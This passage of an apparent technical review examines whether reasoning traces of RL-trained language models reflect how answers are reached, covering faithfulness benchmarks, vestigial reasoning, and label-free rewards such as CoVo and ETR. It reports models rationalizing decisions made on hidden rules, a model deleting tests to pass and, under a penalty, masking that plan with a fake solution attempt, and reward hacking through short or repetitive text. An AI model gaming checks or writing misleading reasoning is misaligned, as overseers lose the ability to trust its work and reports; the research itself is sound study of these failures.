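Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted bad reasoning to see whether models would handle it coherently. For 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. They counted the model as faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

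- In its normal response, the trace and the answer agree.
- In its response to the planted argument, each part agrees with what came before or openly identifies the flaw.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning, its answer, or both.

Twelve open models failed in about half the cases. Han and colleagues then compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. "Supervised" here means trained to imitate example responses.

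| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score by 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. Han and colleagues attribute this to rewards that check the format and the final answer but not whether the reasoning supports that answer. Reinforcement learning applied directly to MiMo's base model hardly changed the score, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. The fully trained MiMo scored 86% on legal questions and 7% on mathematics.

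That low score on mathematics may partly reflect skill. Many failures were what Han and colleagues call silent corrections, in which the model departs from the planted argument without explaining what was wrong with it, as a strong solver often will. The third condition is stricter still, failing even a model that points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, because the answer has not changed. Training that makes a model better at recovering from mistakes could therefore lower its score. A model that had fixed its answer in advance and ignored the planted text would produce similar results, so the drop is compatible with early commitment but is not good evidence for it.

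A similar drift appeared within single training runs. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, on questions about counting and spatial relations. A correct answer in the required format received a reward of 1, and the format alone received 0.1. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the reasoning trace's conclusion matched the final answer less often. Results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets.

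Zhao and colleagues call this agreement "faithfulness", though they acknowledge that the word usually means something stronger. Agreement is a poor test for rationalization, since a justification written after the fact can agree with the answer perfectly, so rewarding it isn't a complete remedy. When the researchers gave credit only for correct answers with a matching trace, agreement held up, but a model can also earn that credit by fitting the trace to the answer.

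These visual tasks may not need much written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues took five publicly available models, all trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, and replaced their traces with a one-line stub. Across five benchmarks, the changes in accuracy ranged from −2.3 to +6.2 points. When an answer depends so little on the trace, an outcome reward does little to keep the trace and the answer consistent.

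### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) conclude the opposite in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, that reinforcement learning is what makes models use their reasoning. They prompted 16 models to think step by step, deleted one sentence from the response, and asked the model to answer again from the question and the remaining sentences. They call the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer "necessity". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, necessity was 91.3% for a model they call DeepSeek-R1-32B and 3.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 8.8% for GPT-5.4.

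These gaps are very large, but they are weak evidence about outcome training, because the models differ in many other ways and the labels for how they were trained are unreliable. "DeepSeek-R1-32B" is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is grouped with the models that lack such training, did go through reinforcement learning. So did GPT-OSS-120B, whose necessity was 10.9%. Basu and Chakraborty also put Grok-4's reasoning mode among the models without such training. They note that xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model and that they classified it by its behaviour, which makes the argument partly circular. Six small models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 55% on the same problems.

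Low necessity also doesn't mean that a model decided in advance. On GSM8K, writing out the steps raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 points over answering directly, so the trace as a whole clearly mattered. Its responses averaged seven sentences, and removing one would usually leave the result, or enough to reconstruct it, in the others. Garcia's experiments showed that some models readily copy a result that is already written.

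High necessity can also come from errors in recording a model's answers. An early version of the analysis gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73% on sorting news articles by topic, but the program that extracted its answers was misreading them. The corrected figure was 3.5%. Something similar may have happened with o4-mini. Given a film review and a single sentence of reasoning, it recovered its original answer, positive or negative, only 1.6% of the time, when guessing would have worked about half the time. Blank or unreadable replies would explain this, and they would also inflate necessity, because each one would count as a changed answer.

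Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how hard the task is for the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that edited one step of a trace, cut off the rest and had a Gemma model continue. Edits to the wording on GSM8K carried through to the answer 6.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for edits to the numbers on harder multi-step arithmetic problems. Task difficulty, meaning how often the model normally fails, accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the statistical analysis could explain, and the kind of edit for 0.8%. Grade-school problems are easier for the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 than for a 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger model would depend less on any given step, however it was trained.

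The evidence is mixed on whether outcome training weakens reliance on the trace simply by making tasks easier. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, reliance rose most consistently on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, presumably because the model had learned to do the necessary work in writing. But across all 40 tasks, the correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in CIR was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance.

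### More checking after the answer has appeared

Outcome training can also add text after the answer, too late to help produce it. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correctness and format. In each successful trace, they found the first sentence by which a program could extract the correct answer, then counted the words associated with checking before and after that point. Both counts rose during training. Successful traces also repeated their answers more often than failed traces for the same question.

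GRPO has no way to tell the useful part of a successful trace from the rest. If the answer first appears in sentence *k*, the update is roughly

*A* × (push towards sentences 1 to *k* + push towards the sentences after *k*)

where *A* is the advantage of the whole trace. In the earlier example with 4 correct traces out of 16, each correct trace had an advantage of +1.73. The sentence that works out the answer gets +1.73, and so does the fifth sentence confirming it. If successful traces contain slightly more repetition to begin with, training will tend to amplify it.

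The initial difference could arise simply because a trace that finds the answer early has more room left to repeat it. Some of the later checking may also be worthwhile, since the first answer can be wrong. The growth has limits, too. When Wei and colleagues applied further GRPO to three Qwen3 models that already produced long reasoning, the traces became 2–9% shorter on average.

Longer endings nonetheless make a model appear to commit earlier, even when it takes just as long to decide. Suppose a model settles on its answer at token 600 of a 1,000-token trace, which is 60% of the way through. If training adds 500 tokens of checking at the end, the commitment point moves to 40%, although the model still settles at token 600. CIR also falls, because it averages over every token. A study of a process reward should therefore report the commitment point both in tokens and as a percentage.

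### Reasoning left over from training

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* applies a similar argument to the text before the answer. Its title compares such text to vestigial organs, which evolution leaves in place after they have lost their use. Its main example is an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model approves or rejects loan applications and earns its reward by following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The proposed mechanism works like this:

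1. Early in training, the model writes about an applicant's income and debts and happens to approve a Canadian.
2. The reward reinforces the approval along with the text that came before it, even if that text never mentioned nationality.
3. After many such cases, the model learns to go by nationality. It may do this in writing, or in the internal computation that produces the word "approve".
4. Once it can apply the rule internally, mentioning nationality earns nothing extra. Dropping the discussion of income and debts earns nothing extra either, so the discussion stays.

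Arditi tested this by forcing the trained model to give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with its trace. Without the trace, it did so 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that no longer asked for an analysis. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning is vestigial. That conclusion is too strong, because the trace may still have helped the model follow the rule.

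The mechanism also predicts what the leftover text will be about. Arditi and colleagues tried other rules, including one that rewarded approving applicants with positive net income and one that rewarded approving those with negative net income. Before training, a model that mentions income usually favours the applicant with more of it. Mentioning income is therefore correlated with reward under the positive-income rule, and training encourages it. Under the negative-income rule, it is correlated with the wrong decision, so training favours traces that play income down or discuss something else, such as the applicant's degree. More generally, training tended to make a model mention the relevant attribute more often when using it had been correlated with correct answers at the start, and less often when it had not.

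A model trained on the perverse rule can thus decide by income while writing about education. If nothing in that discussion would have changed the decision, the discussion is rationalization produced by an outcome reward alone. The loan task makes this easy because the rule is simple enough for the model to apply without writing anything down. On problems that need written calculation, the same reward would favour traces that include the calculation.

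The essay also discusses an OpenAI experiment that included the right control, training on outcome rewards alone. OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on by deleting the tests. In the control, the model stated this plan openly and briefly in its trace. When OpenAI added a penalty for visibly planning to cheat, the model wrote a long apparent attempt to solve the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. The model cheated in both cases, so only the misleading trace can be attributed to the penalty.

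## Rewarding steady convergence on the model's own answer

An outcome reward requires an answer key, which is expensive or unavailable for many questions. Zhang and colleagues used their finding that correct traces settle early to build CoVo (short for consistency and volatility), a reward that needs no key. A trace scores well if the model favours the trace's final answer early and keeps favouring it, whether or not that answer is right.

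### How CoVo scores a trace

For each training question, the model writes 16 traces, which often end in several different answers. A program splits each trace into steps, for example at line breaks. State *s*ᵢ consists of the question and the first *i* steps, so *s*₀ is the question alone. At every state, the program computes the model's distance to each of the answers:

*d*(*s*ᵢ, *y*) = −(1/|*y*|) × sum over the tokens of *y* of log *p*(token | *s*ᵢ and the earlier tokens of *y*)

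Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in answer *y*, and *p* is the probability the model gives to each of them. A small distance means the model gives the answer a high probability at that point. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.90 gives a distance of 0.11, and a probability of 0.10 gives 2.30. This resembles early answering, except that the model writes nothing and the program only checks the probability of each listed answer.

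Two features summarize the distances over the *T* states of a trace:

Consistency = share of states at which the trace's own final answer is the closest one

Volatility = (index *i* of the last state at which another answer is closer) / *T*

The volatility formula gives the position of the last state before the commitment point, as a fraction of the trace. Rewarding low volatility therefore means rewarding early commitment, almost by definition. The name is misleading because the formula does not measure how often the favoured answer changes.

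Treating the six checkpoints of the example traces as states 0 to 5 gives these scores:

| Trace | Consistency | Last state favouring the rival | Volatility | Consistency − volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 6/6 = 1.00 | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| GRADUAL | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.17 |
| WAVERING | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | −0.17 |

WAVERING scores below GRADUAL because it commits later, not because it changes its answer five times. A trace that kept the rival answer through checkpoint 5 and then switched only once would score even lower, at −0.50. A belief of 0.51 also counts as much as one of 0.99.

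### Every trace with the same answer gets the same reward

The simpler version of CoVo averages these differences over all *G* traces that end in the same answer, and gives each of those traces the average:

*r*(linear) = (1/*G*) × sum of (consistency − volatility) over the *G* traces

EARLY, GRADUAL and WAVERING follow very different trajectories but all end in the same answer, so each gets the same reward, (1.00 + 0.17 − 0.17)/3 = 0.33.

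The reward still favors a trace that settles early, but less strongly as more traces share its answer. Suppose ten of the 16 traces end in answer A. Replacing a WAVERING trace among them with an EARLY one improves that trace's own score by 1.17, but raises the shared reward by only 0.117. The other nine traces, including any that settle late, gain the same amount. Over many samples, early-settling traces will still coincide with slightly higher rewards, so some pressure towards them remains. This pressure is strongest for a trace whose answer no other trace shares, because its reward rises by the full 1.17.

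The reward mostly influences which answer the model gives. Suppose nine traces end in A and look like WAVERING, while seven end in B and look like GRADUAL. The A traces get −0.17 and the B traces get 0.17, so training moves the model towards B, even though A is more common.

The formula also favors the model's first guess. State 0 contains only the question, so it is the same for every trace, and (barring ties) only one answer, the first guess, can be closest there. Traces that end in that answer get credit for state 0, and traces that end in another answer don't, even if the first guess was wrong. The credit is small in a long trace, adding about 0.03 to consistency if there are 30 states. But the first few steps may not shift the model's belief much, and then traces that end in the first guess get credit for those states too.

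### In the vector version, late commitment costs less

Zhang and colleagues prefer a second version, which they designed to be less sensitive to unusual traces. It represents each trace as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It then adds up the arrows of all traces with the same answer and divides the length of the result by *G*:

*r*(vector) = (1/*G*) × √[(Σ Conᵢ cos Volᵢ)² + (Σ Conᵢ sin Volᵢ)²]

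When arrows point in the same direction, their combined length is the sum of their lengths, whatever that direction is. So if all traces in a group have the same volatility, the reward is their average consistency, whether that volatility is 0 or 0.9. For a single trace, volatility has no effect on the reward, so GRADUAL and WAVERING would each score 0.50 alone. Differences in volatility within a group do lower the reward, but by at most about 12% of the average consistency, because every angle lies between 0 and 1 radian. The three example traces together score 0.64, compared with an average consistency of 0.67.

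Zhang and colleagues say that this version, like the linear one, gives a lower reward when volatility rises. In their proof, they rewrite the reward so that volatility appears only in terms such as cos(Vol₁ − Vol₂), which depend on differences between traces. To show that a rise in one trace's volatility lowers the reward, they then assume that the rise takes the trace further from its group. But if the trace starts below the others, a rise can bring it closer to them and raise the reward. For example, GRADUAL and WAVERING together score 0.493, and replacing GRADUAL with a second WAVERING raises the score to 0.500, even though the new trace commits later. In the linear version, the same replacement lowers the reward from 0 to −0.17.

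The vector version still favours early commitment, but through consistency. Every state after the commitment point counts as consistent, so a trace that commits early always has high consistency.

### The curiosity bonus and the results

Both versions work by comparing traces with different answers. Training tends to make a model's answers more alike, which leaves less to compare, so Zhang and colleagues add a curiosity bonus for each step:

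curiosity = average of −log *p* over the tokens of the step − ln(KL + 1)

The first term is large when the model writes text to which it had assigned a low probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution, and subtracting it keeps a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the bonus. This bonus is the only part of the reward that can differ between two traces with the same answer. It depends on the wording, so a model could earn it by varying the text around an answer it had already chosen.

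Zhang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics questions without using the answers. This table gives their accuracy on MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | GRPO with an answer key | Majority voting | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.6% | 67.4% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

Training with CoVo worked as well as training with an answer key, and the gains carried over to other subjects. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 73.6% to 75.7% on CommonsenseQA. But majority voting, which rewards the most common answer regardless of how the traces reached it, did nearly as well. CoVo solved only one or two more of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Most of the improvement may therefore come from choosing an answer to reinforce, with the shape of the trajectory adding little.

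The ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the reward, also leave the role of volatility unclear. None removed volatility while keeping consistency, or the reverse. For the smaller Qwen model, the vector version scored 68.0% on MATH-500 without the curiosity bonus, and the linear version scored 66.4%. With only the bonus, accuracy was 61.8%, below that of the untrained model. For Llama, the vector version did better without the bonus than with it on three of seven benchmarks. The linear version gives volatility more weight but was no more accurate on mathematics, so penalizing late commitment more heavily doesn't seem to have helped there.

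The main experiments don't show whether CoVo made models commit earlier. They report accuracy, how well the reward tracked correctness, and the diversity of the reasoning text, but not commitment points before and after training. Zhang and colleagues could have made this comparison easily, since volatility is already nearly a commitment point. Computing it for the untrained model, the CoVo model and the GRPO model would show whether the reward made models decide earlier.

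The diversity results are weak evidence about when the model settles on an answer, because a model can vary its wording while its answer stays fixed from the first line. On mathematics problems, the entropy of the smaller Qwen model's reasoning text fell from 0.150 to 0.082 with CoVo and to 0.033 with GRPO. CoVo kept the text more varied than GRPO did, as one would expect from its curiosity bonus.

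### Does early convergence mark correct answers?

CoVo depends on the premise that a model settles on an answer earlier when that answer is right. Zhang and colleagues' averages strongly support this. On MATH-500, the model last favoured a different answer 27% of the way through correct traces and 82% of the way through wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 23% and 76%.

The popularity of an answer among the traces might explain some of this gap. Suppose 12 of 16 traces reach the right answer. That answer was probably already the most likely one before the model wrote anything, so those 12 traces start out consistent with their final answer, while the other four move away from it. If the 12 had reached a wrong answer, the wrong traces would be the more consistent ones. On a benchmark where a model is usually right, the popular answer is largely the correct one too, so averages can't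 separate the two effects.

GPQA is a better check, because the untrained models got only 30–36% of its questions right. The gap there was nearly as large, at 39% against 87%, which suggests that popularity isn't the whole explanation. The 87% figure needs some caution, however, because the standard deviation printed beside it is 0.785. That is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

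A similar pattern appears in longer traces. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, gave Qwen3-4B questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and asked it for an answer at natural breaks in its traces, such as new paragraphs or the word "Wait". Confidence typically became high well before the end of correct traces but often fluctuated in wrong ones. Correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens, compared with more than 25,000 for wrong traces. Confidence early in a trace best distinguished correct traces from wrong ones. Later, it rose in wrong traces too, and the two groups overlapped more.

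Hosseini and colleagues turned this into a rule for ending traces, called CoDE-Stop. After each step *i*, the program compares the confidence *c*ᵢ with the previous value and marks the step as unstable if

2*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 gives 0.40 and counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 gives 0.80 and doesn't. The program stops the trace when confidence is high enough or when a count of unstable steps, weighted toward early ones, passes a limit. This rule reduced total token use by 25–50% compared with full-length reasoning. Giving later steps more weight worsened the trade-off between accuracy and savings, which supports the idea that early confidence is more informative.

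Trace length accounts for much of this success. When the researchers rescaled the weights to sum to one, so that long traces no longer got higher counts, the savings almost disappeared. They also forced an answer from any trace that reached 32,000 tokens. The average was above 25,000, so many of the wrong traces presumably hit that limit before settling on an answer. Those traces add to the link between late convergence and wrong answers, but the model was cut off before it finished reasoning.

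The exceptions come from Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They cut a trace partway, let the model continue freely 128 times, and recorded two quantities:

Potential = share of continuations that reach the correct answer

Stability = share of continuations that reach the original trace's answer, right or wrong

Correct traces did not always have higher stability. In some examples, the model headed firmly towards a wrong answer from very early on. The researchers show only individual curves and give no overall rate, so the result is compatible with the large average gaps that Zhang and colleagues found. But it means CoVo would give some wrong traces close to the maximum reward.

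Stability and forced answers also measure different things. If a model always gets a long multiplication right, stability is high from the start, because nearly every continuation ends in the same product. The model may still be unable to state the product until it has worked through the calculation. High early stability therefore means that the outcome is predictable, but the model may not have decided yet.

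Bachmann and colleagues found that many correct traces were unsteady. On AIME 2024 problems that each model sometimes got wrong, the chance of success rose without significant setbacks in 15–45% of correct traces, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 70B, 40% of correct traces contained a tangent, a stretch of reasoning that sharply lowered the chance of success before the model recovered. A reward for steadiness would put such traces at a disadvantage.

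Converging late doesn't guarantee that the reasoning produced the answer. In 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, potential stayed near zero until it spiked at the end, a pattern Bachmann and colleagues link to lucky guesses. One trace from another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ended in a correct "80" that didn't follow from anything before it, and the trace included a statement that the model was guessing.

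Steadiness tracks correctness reasonably well on average, which is enough for a stopping rule. CoDE-Stop acts on a model that has already been trained, so an exception results in one wrong or truncated answer. But a reward also changes the model that produces the signal. If some wrong answers come with steady trajectories, training will make such answers more common, and steadiness will become a less reliable sign of correctness.

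### Rewarding a model's own confidence sharpens what it already believes

A broader result describes where such training leads. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards that a program computes from the model's own outputs or probabilities, with no answer key. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They classify CoVo as one of these. The simplest are easy to write down, and each deteriorated in its own way when the researchers used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

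| Reward | Formula for one trace | How it deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 if its answer is the most common in the sample, otherwise 0 | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of its tokens | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of its tokens | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | −(average entropy of the next-token distribution) | Repetitive text |

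The last three failures are cases of reward hacking. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so short responses score higher. Repeated phrases are highly predictable, so they raise average confidence without any progress on the problem.

Majority voting avoids those shortcuts, and He and colleagues use it for their main proof. They start from a standard training objective, which is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The constant β controls how strongly the objective discourages change. This objective has a known solution:

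new probability of a trace = old probability × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. With majority voting, *r* is 1 for traces that end in the most common answer and 0 for the rest. If *p* is the total probability of the traces with that answer, it becomes:

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

Each round thus multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). Take a question on which a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per round:

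| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% | 99% |
| B | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
| C | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 0.4% |

Training raises the success rate from 40% to 99% if A is correct, but lowers it from 35% to almost zero if B is correct. The reward is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. He and colleagues call this process sharpening, because it makes the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often.

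Real updates move only part of the way to the ideal solution, but the trend is the same. The researchers trained a model on single MATH-500 problems with 1,024 sampled traces each. On one problem, the most common answer's share rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50. The proof assumes that the same answer remains the most common throughout, which held in these runs.

The proof also has a consequence for when a model decides. In the limit, the model gives only answer A, but the traces that lead to A keep their relative probabilities. If the model was twice as likely to write GRADUAL as EARLY before training, it still is afterwards. In this idealized setting, majority voting changes which answer the model gives but not how it reaches that answer. A neural network can't adjust each trace separately, so actual training may behave differently.

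The conclusion would then depend on the measure used. By Bachmann's stability measure, the sharpened model looks decided before its first word, because 99% of its continuations end in A. Early answering could still show belief in A rising gradually as the model works through the problem. A study that used only the stability measure might report that training had taught the model to decide first, when it had only made the outcome more predictable.

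### Does the result apply to CoVo?

He and colleagues say in their abstract that all rewards of this kind converge towards sharpening, but they prove this fully only for majority voting. For several other rewards they give only a sketch, and CoVo doesn't appear in the general formula the sketch relies on.

CoVo can also favor a different answer from majority voting. For any two answers, the ideal update multiplies the odds between them by exp(difference in reward/β). In the earlier example of nine WAVERING-like traces for A and seven GRADUAL-like traces for B, the odds of B against A start at 7 to 9, or 0.78. The reward difference is 0.33, so with β = 1 one round multiplies the odds by 1.4, to 1.09, and B moves ahead. If steadiness does track correctness on that question, CoVo has corrected the model's preference for A, which majority voting would have strengthened.

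But this reward doesn't protect against a model that is steadily wrong. Zhang and colleagues criticize majority voting because a model could earn full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Such a model would do just as well on consistency and volatility. If all 16 traces end in 0, there is no competing answer, so consistency is 1 and volatility is 0. Zhang and colleagues focus on questions with more than one sampled answer, which excludes that extreme case but not a question with 15 zeros and one other answer. There, the zeros would usually score higher if the model favoured 0 at every state.

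Zhang and colleagues reply that wrong answers tend to have low consistency, so the reward shouldn't encourage them. They also found that CoVo's reward stayed accurate during training and was more stable than majority voting. But they trained for only one pass through the questions, and He and colleagues found that majority voting with well-chosen settings also remained stable for one pass. In He and colleagues' experiments, training broke down after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes, even with the most stable settings they found.

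### When sharpening helps and when it entrenches errors

Sharpening helps at first because a model's most common answer is often right. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding the majority answer initially matched or beat training with an answer key on three benchmarks. Accuracy then fell while the majority-voting reward kept rising.

Training on individual problems shows why. The researchers took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained a fresh copy of the model on each, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it started with.

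The starting model therefore matters a lot. Under majority voting, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly all its reward accuracy by step 200, while a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs stayed above 80%. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40.

Small training sets were an exception. Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 questions but broke down with 512 or more. He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 questions chosen because its most common answer to each was wrong. The model converged on wrong answers to those questions but improved on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. They attribute this to a small set changing the model only locally, and they found that the model did stay closer to its starting point.

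A related test is less convincing. They trained on single problems where the reward favoured wrong answers, and the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. But both problems had already improved in the earlier experiment, so they were known to respond well to sharpening. Randomly chosen problems would have made a fairer test.

Chance also affects which answer training reinforces. In the example with A at 40% and B at 35%, B will outnumber A in about a third of samples of 16. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* by holding one response fixed and drawing 100 different sets of other responses to group with it. Under four label-free rewards, the same response often had a positive advantage in one set and a negative one in another. With an answer key, a correct response never had a negative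 advantage and a wrong one never had a positive advantage. CoVo wasn't among the four, but its rewards also depend on which other traces the model samples.

Wang and colleagues address the problem by averaging over many possible sets of companions, so each update depends less on luck. This averaging can't correct a model that leans towards the wrong answer. If B is correct but A leads by five points, averaging makes training favour A more reliably.

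## Rewarding an early fall in uncertainty

CoVo tracks how strongly the model favors particular answers. The Entropy Trend Reward (ETR) uses the model's uncertainty about its next token, which takes less computation to measure. To encourage shorter traces, it gives a bonus to correct traces in which that uncertainty falls. An earlier design, *PEAR* (2025), penalized high uncertainty throughout the reasoning. *ETR* argues that good reasoning often starts out exploratory, so a reward should depend on the trend in uncertainty.

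A program splits the trace into steps at blank lines and computes the entropy after each one:

*H*ₜ = −(sum of *p* log *p* over all possible next tokens)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An even choice among about seven tokens has an entropy of 2 nats, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. The drop in entropy at step *t* is Δₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ − *H*ₜ, which is negative if uncertainty rises.

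### Equal rewards for every drop cancel out

The obvious reward is the sum of all the drops, but the intermediate values cancel:

(*H*₁ − *H*₂) + (*H*₂ − *H*₃) + … + (*H*_T₋₁ − *H*_T) = *H*₁ − *H*_T

A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum. It depends only on the first and last entropies, as these invented six-step paths show. The last column gives ETR's score, explained below.

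| Path | Entropy after steps 1 to 6 | Sum of drops | ETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at the start | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 8.19 |
| Drop, then a spike | 3, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 7.46 |
| Steady fall | 3, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4, 1 | 2 | 5.26 |
| Drop at the end | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Low throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

### The theorem on reward shaping

Rewarding differences between successive states is an old technique called potential-based reward shaping. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, and these can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

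Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it has this form:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = δΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* and *s*′ are successive states, Φ (the potential) is any function of the state, and δ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting (δ = 1), the proof also requires every episode to end eventually, in a state with zero potential. The added rewards then sum to −Φ(start), whatever the learner does. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

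It is easy to overlook that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states, one worth 0 and the other 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 instead of zero, the undiscounted totals become 1,000 and 110, and the learner prefers the state worth 0.

The sum of drops has the required form, with Φ = −*H* and δ = 1, but it breaks the condition at the end because a trace that ends with low entropy keeps the gain. To satisfy the theorem, the program would have to add *H*_T to the reward when the trace stops, which would bring the total to *H*₁. That total still wouldn't be constant in ETR. The program first measures entropy after the model has written one step, so the model can raise *H*₁ by making that step uncertain.

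If the program fixed both problems by starting from the question alone and adding the final reward term, every trace on a question would get the same total added reward. GRPO would subtract that total along with the group's mean, so an added reward that fully satisfied the theorem would have no effect when applied to whole traces. *TACO* (2026), which uses a potential difference to train models that call tools, treats the theorem as an argument for its design, not a guarantee, partly because GRPO normalizes rewards within groups.

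Rewards on individual tokens can change the model even when they sum to zero, as with two tokens given credits of +1 and −1, an example from *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026). *ETR* describes its bonus as feedback on every step, but its code adds the bonus to the trace's single reward, and GRPO then gives every token in the trace the same advantage.

### Momentum makes timing count

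To make the path matter, ETR carries part of each drop forward:

*S*ₜ = γ*S*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ, starting from *S*₁ = 0

*R*(entropy) = *S*₂ + *S*₃ + … + *S*_T

The momentum γ is 0.9. Each drop therefore counts in full at its own step, at 90% in the next, at 81% in the one after, and so on until the trace ends. Adding this up gives the weight of the drop at step *t*:

αₜ = (1 − γ^(*T*−*t*+1)) / (1 − γ)

In a six-step trace, the weights on the five changes between steps are 4.10, 3.44, 2.71, 1.90 and 1.00. A drop of 2 nats adds 8.19 to the reward at the first change and 2.00 at the last. If uncertainty rises by 1 nat at step 3 and falls back at step 4, the rise subtracts 3.44 from the reward and the fall adds 2.71, a net loss of 0.73. A steady fall earns less than a sudden early fall of the same size, even though *ETR* describes its aim as steady, progressive reduction.

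The weight barely changes over most of a long trace, so this looks like a reward for deciding quickly only when the trace is very short, as in the six-step example. One printed 667-token trace from a trained 8-billion-parameter model has about nine paragraphs. Counting each paragraph as a step, the 8,500-token traces typical before training would have over 100 steps at that rate. In a 100-step trace, a drop at step 2 has a weight of 10.0 and a drop at step 50 has a weight of 9.95. The weight doesn't fall below half its maximum until the last six changes.

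Rearranging the formula makes this clearer:

*R*(entropy) = α₂ × (*H*₁ − weighted average of *H*₂ to *H*_T)

The weights in the average are proportional to γ^(*T*−*t*), so the last step counts most. In a 100-step trace, the last 20 steps carry 88% of the weight. A one-step spike of 1 nat lowers the reward by 0.9 if it comes just before the final step, and by almost nothing if it comes near the beginning. In long traces, the reward therefore mainly encourages the model to begin uncertain and end with a run of confident steps. It discourages wavering near the end much more than deciding late, and a trace whose entropy is low from the start gets no reward.

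### Extra steps can still add reward

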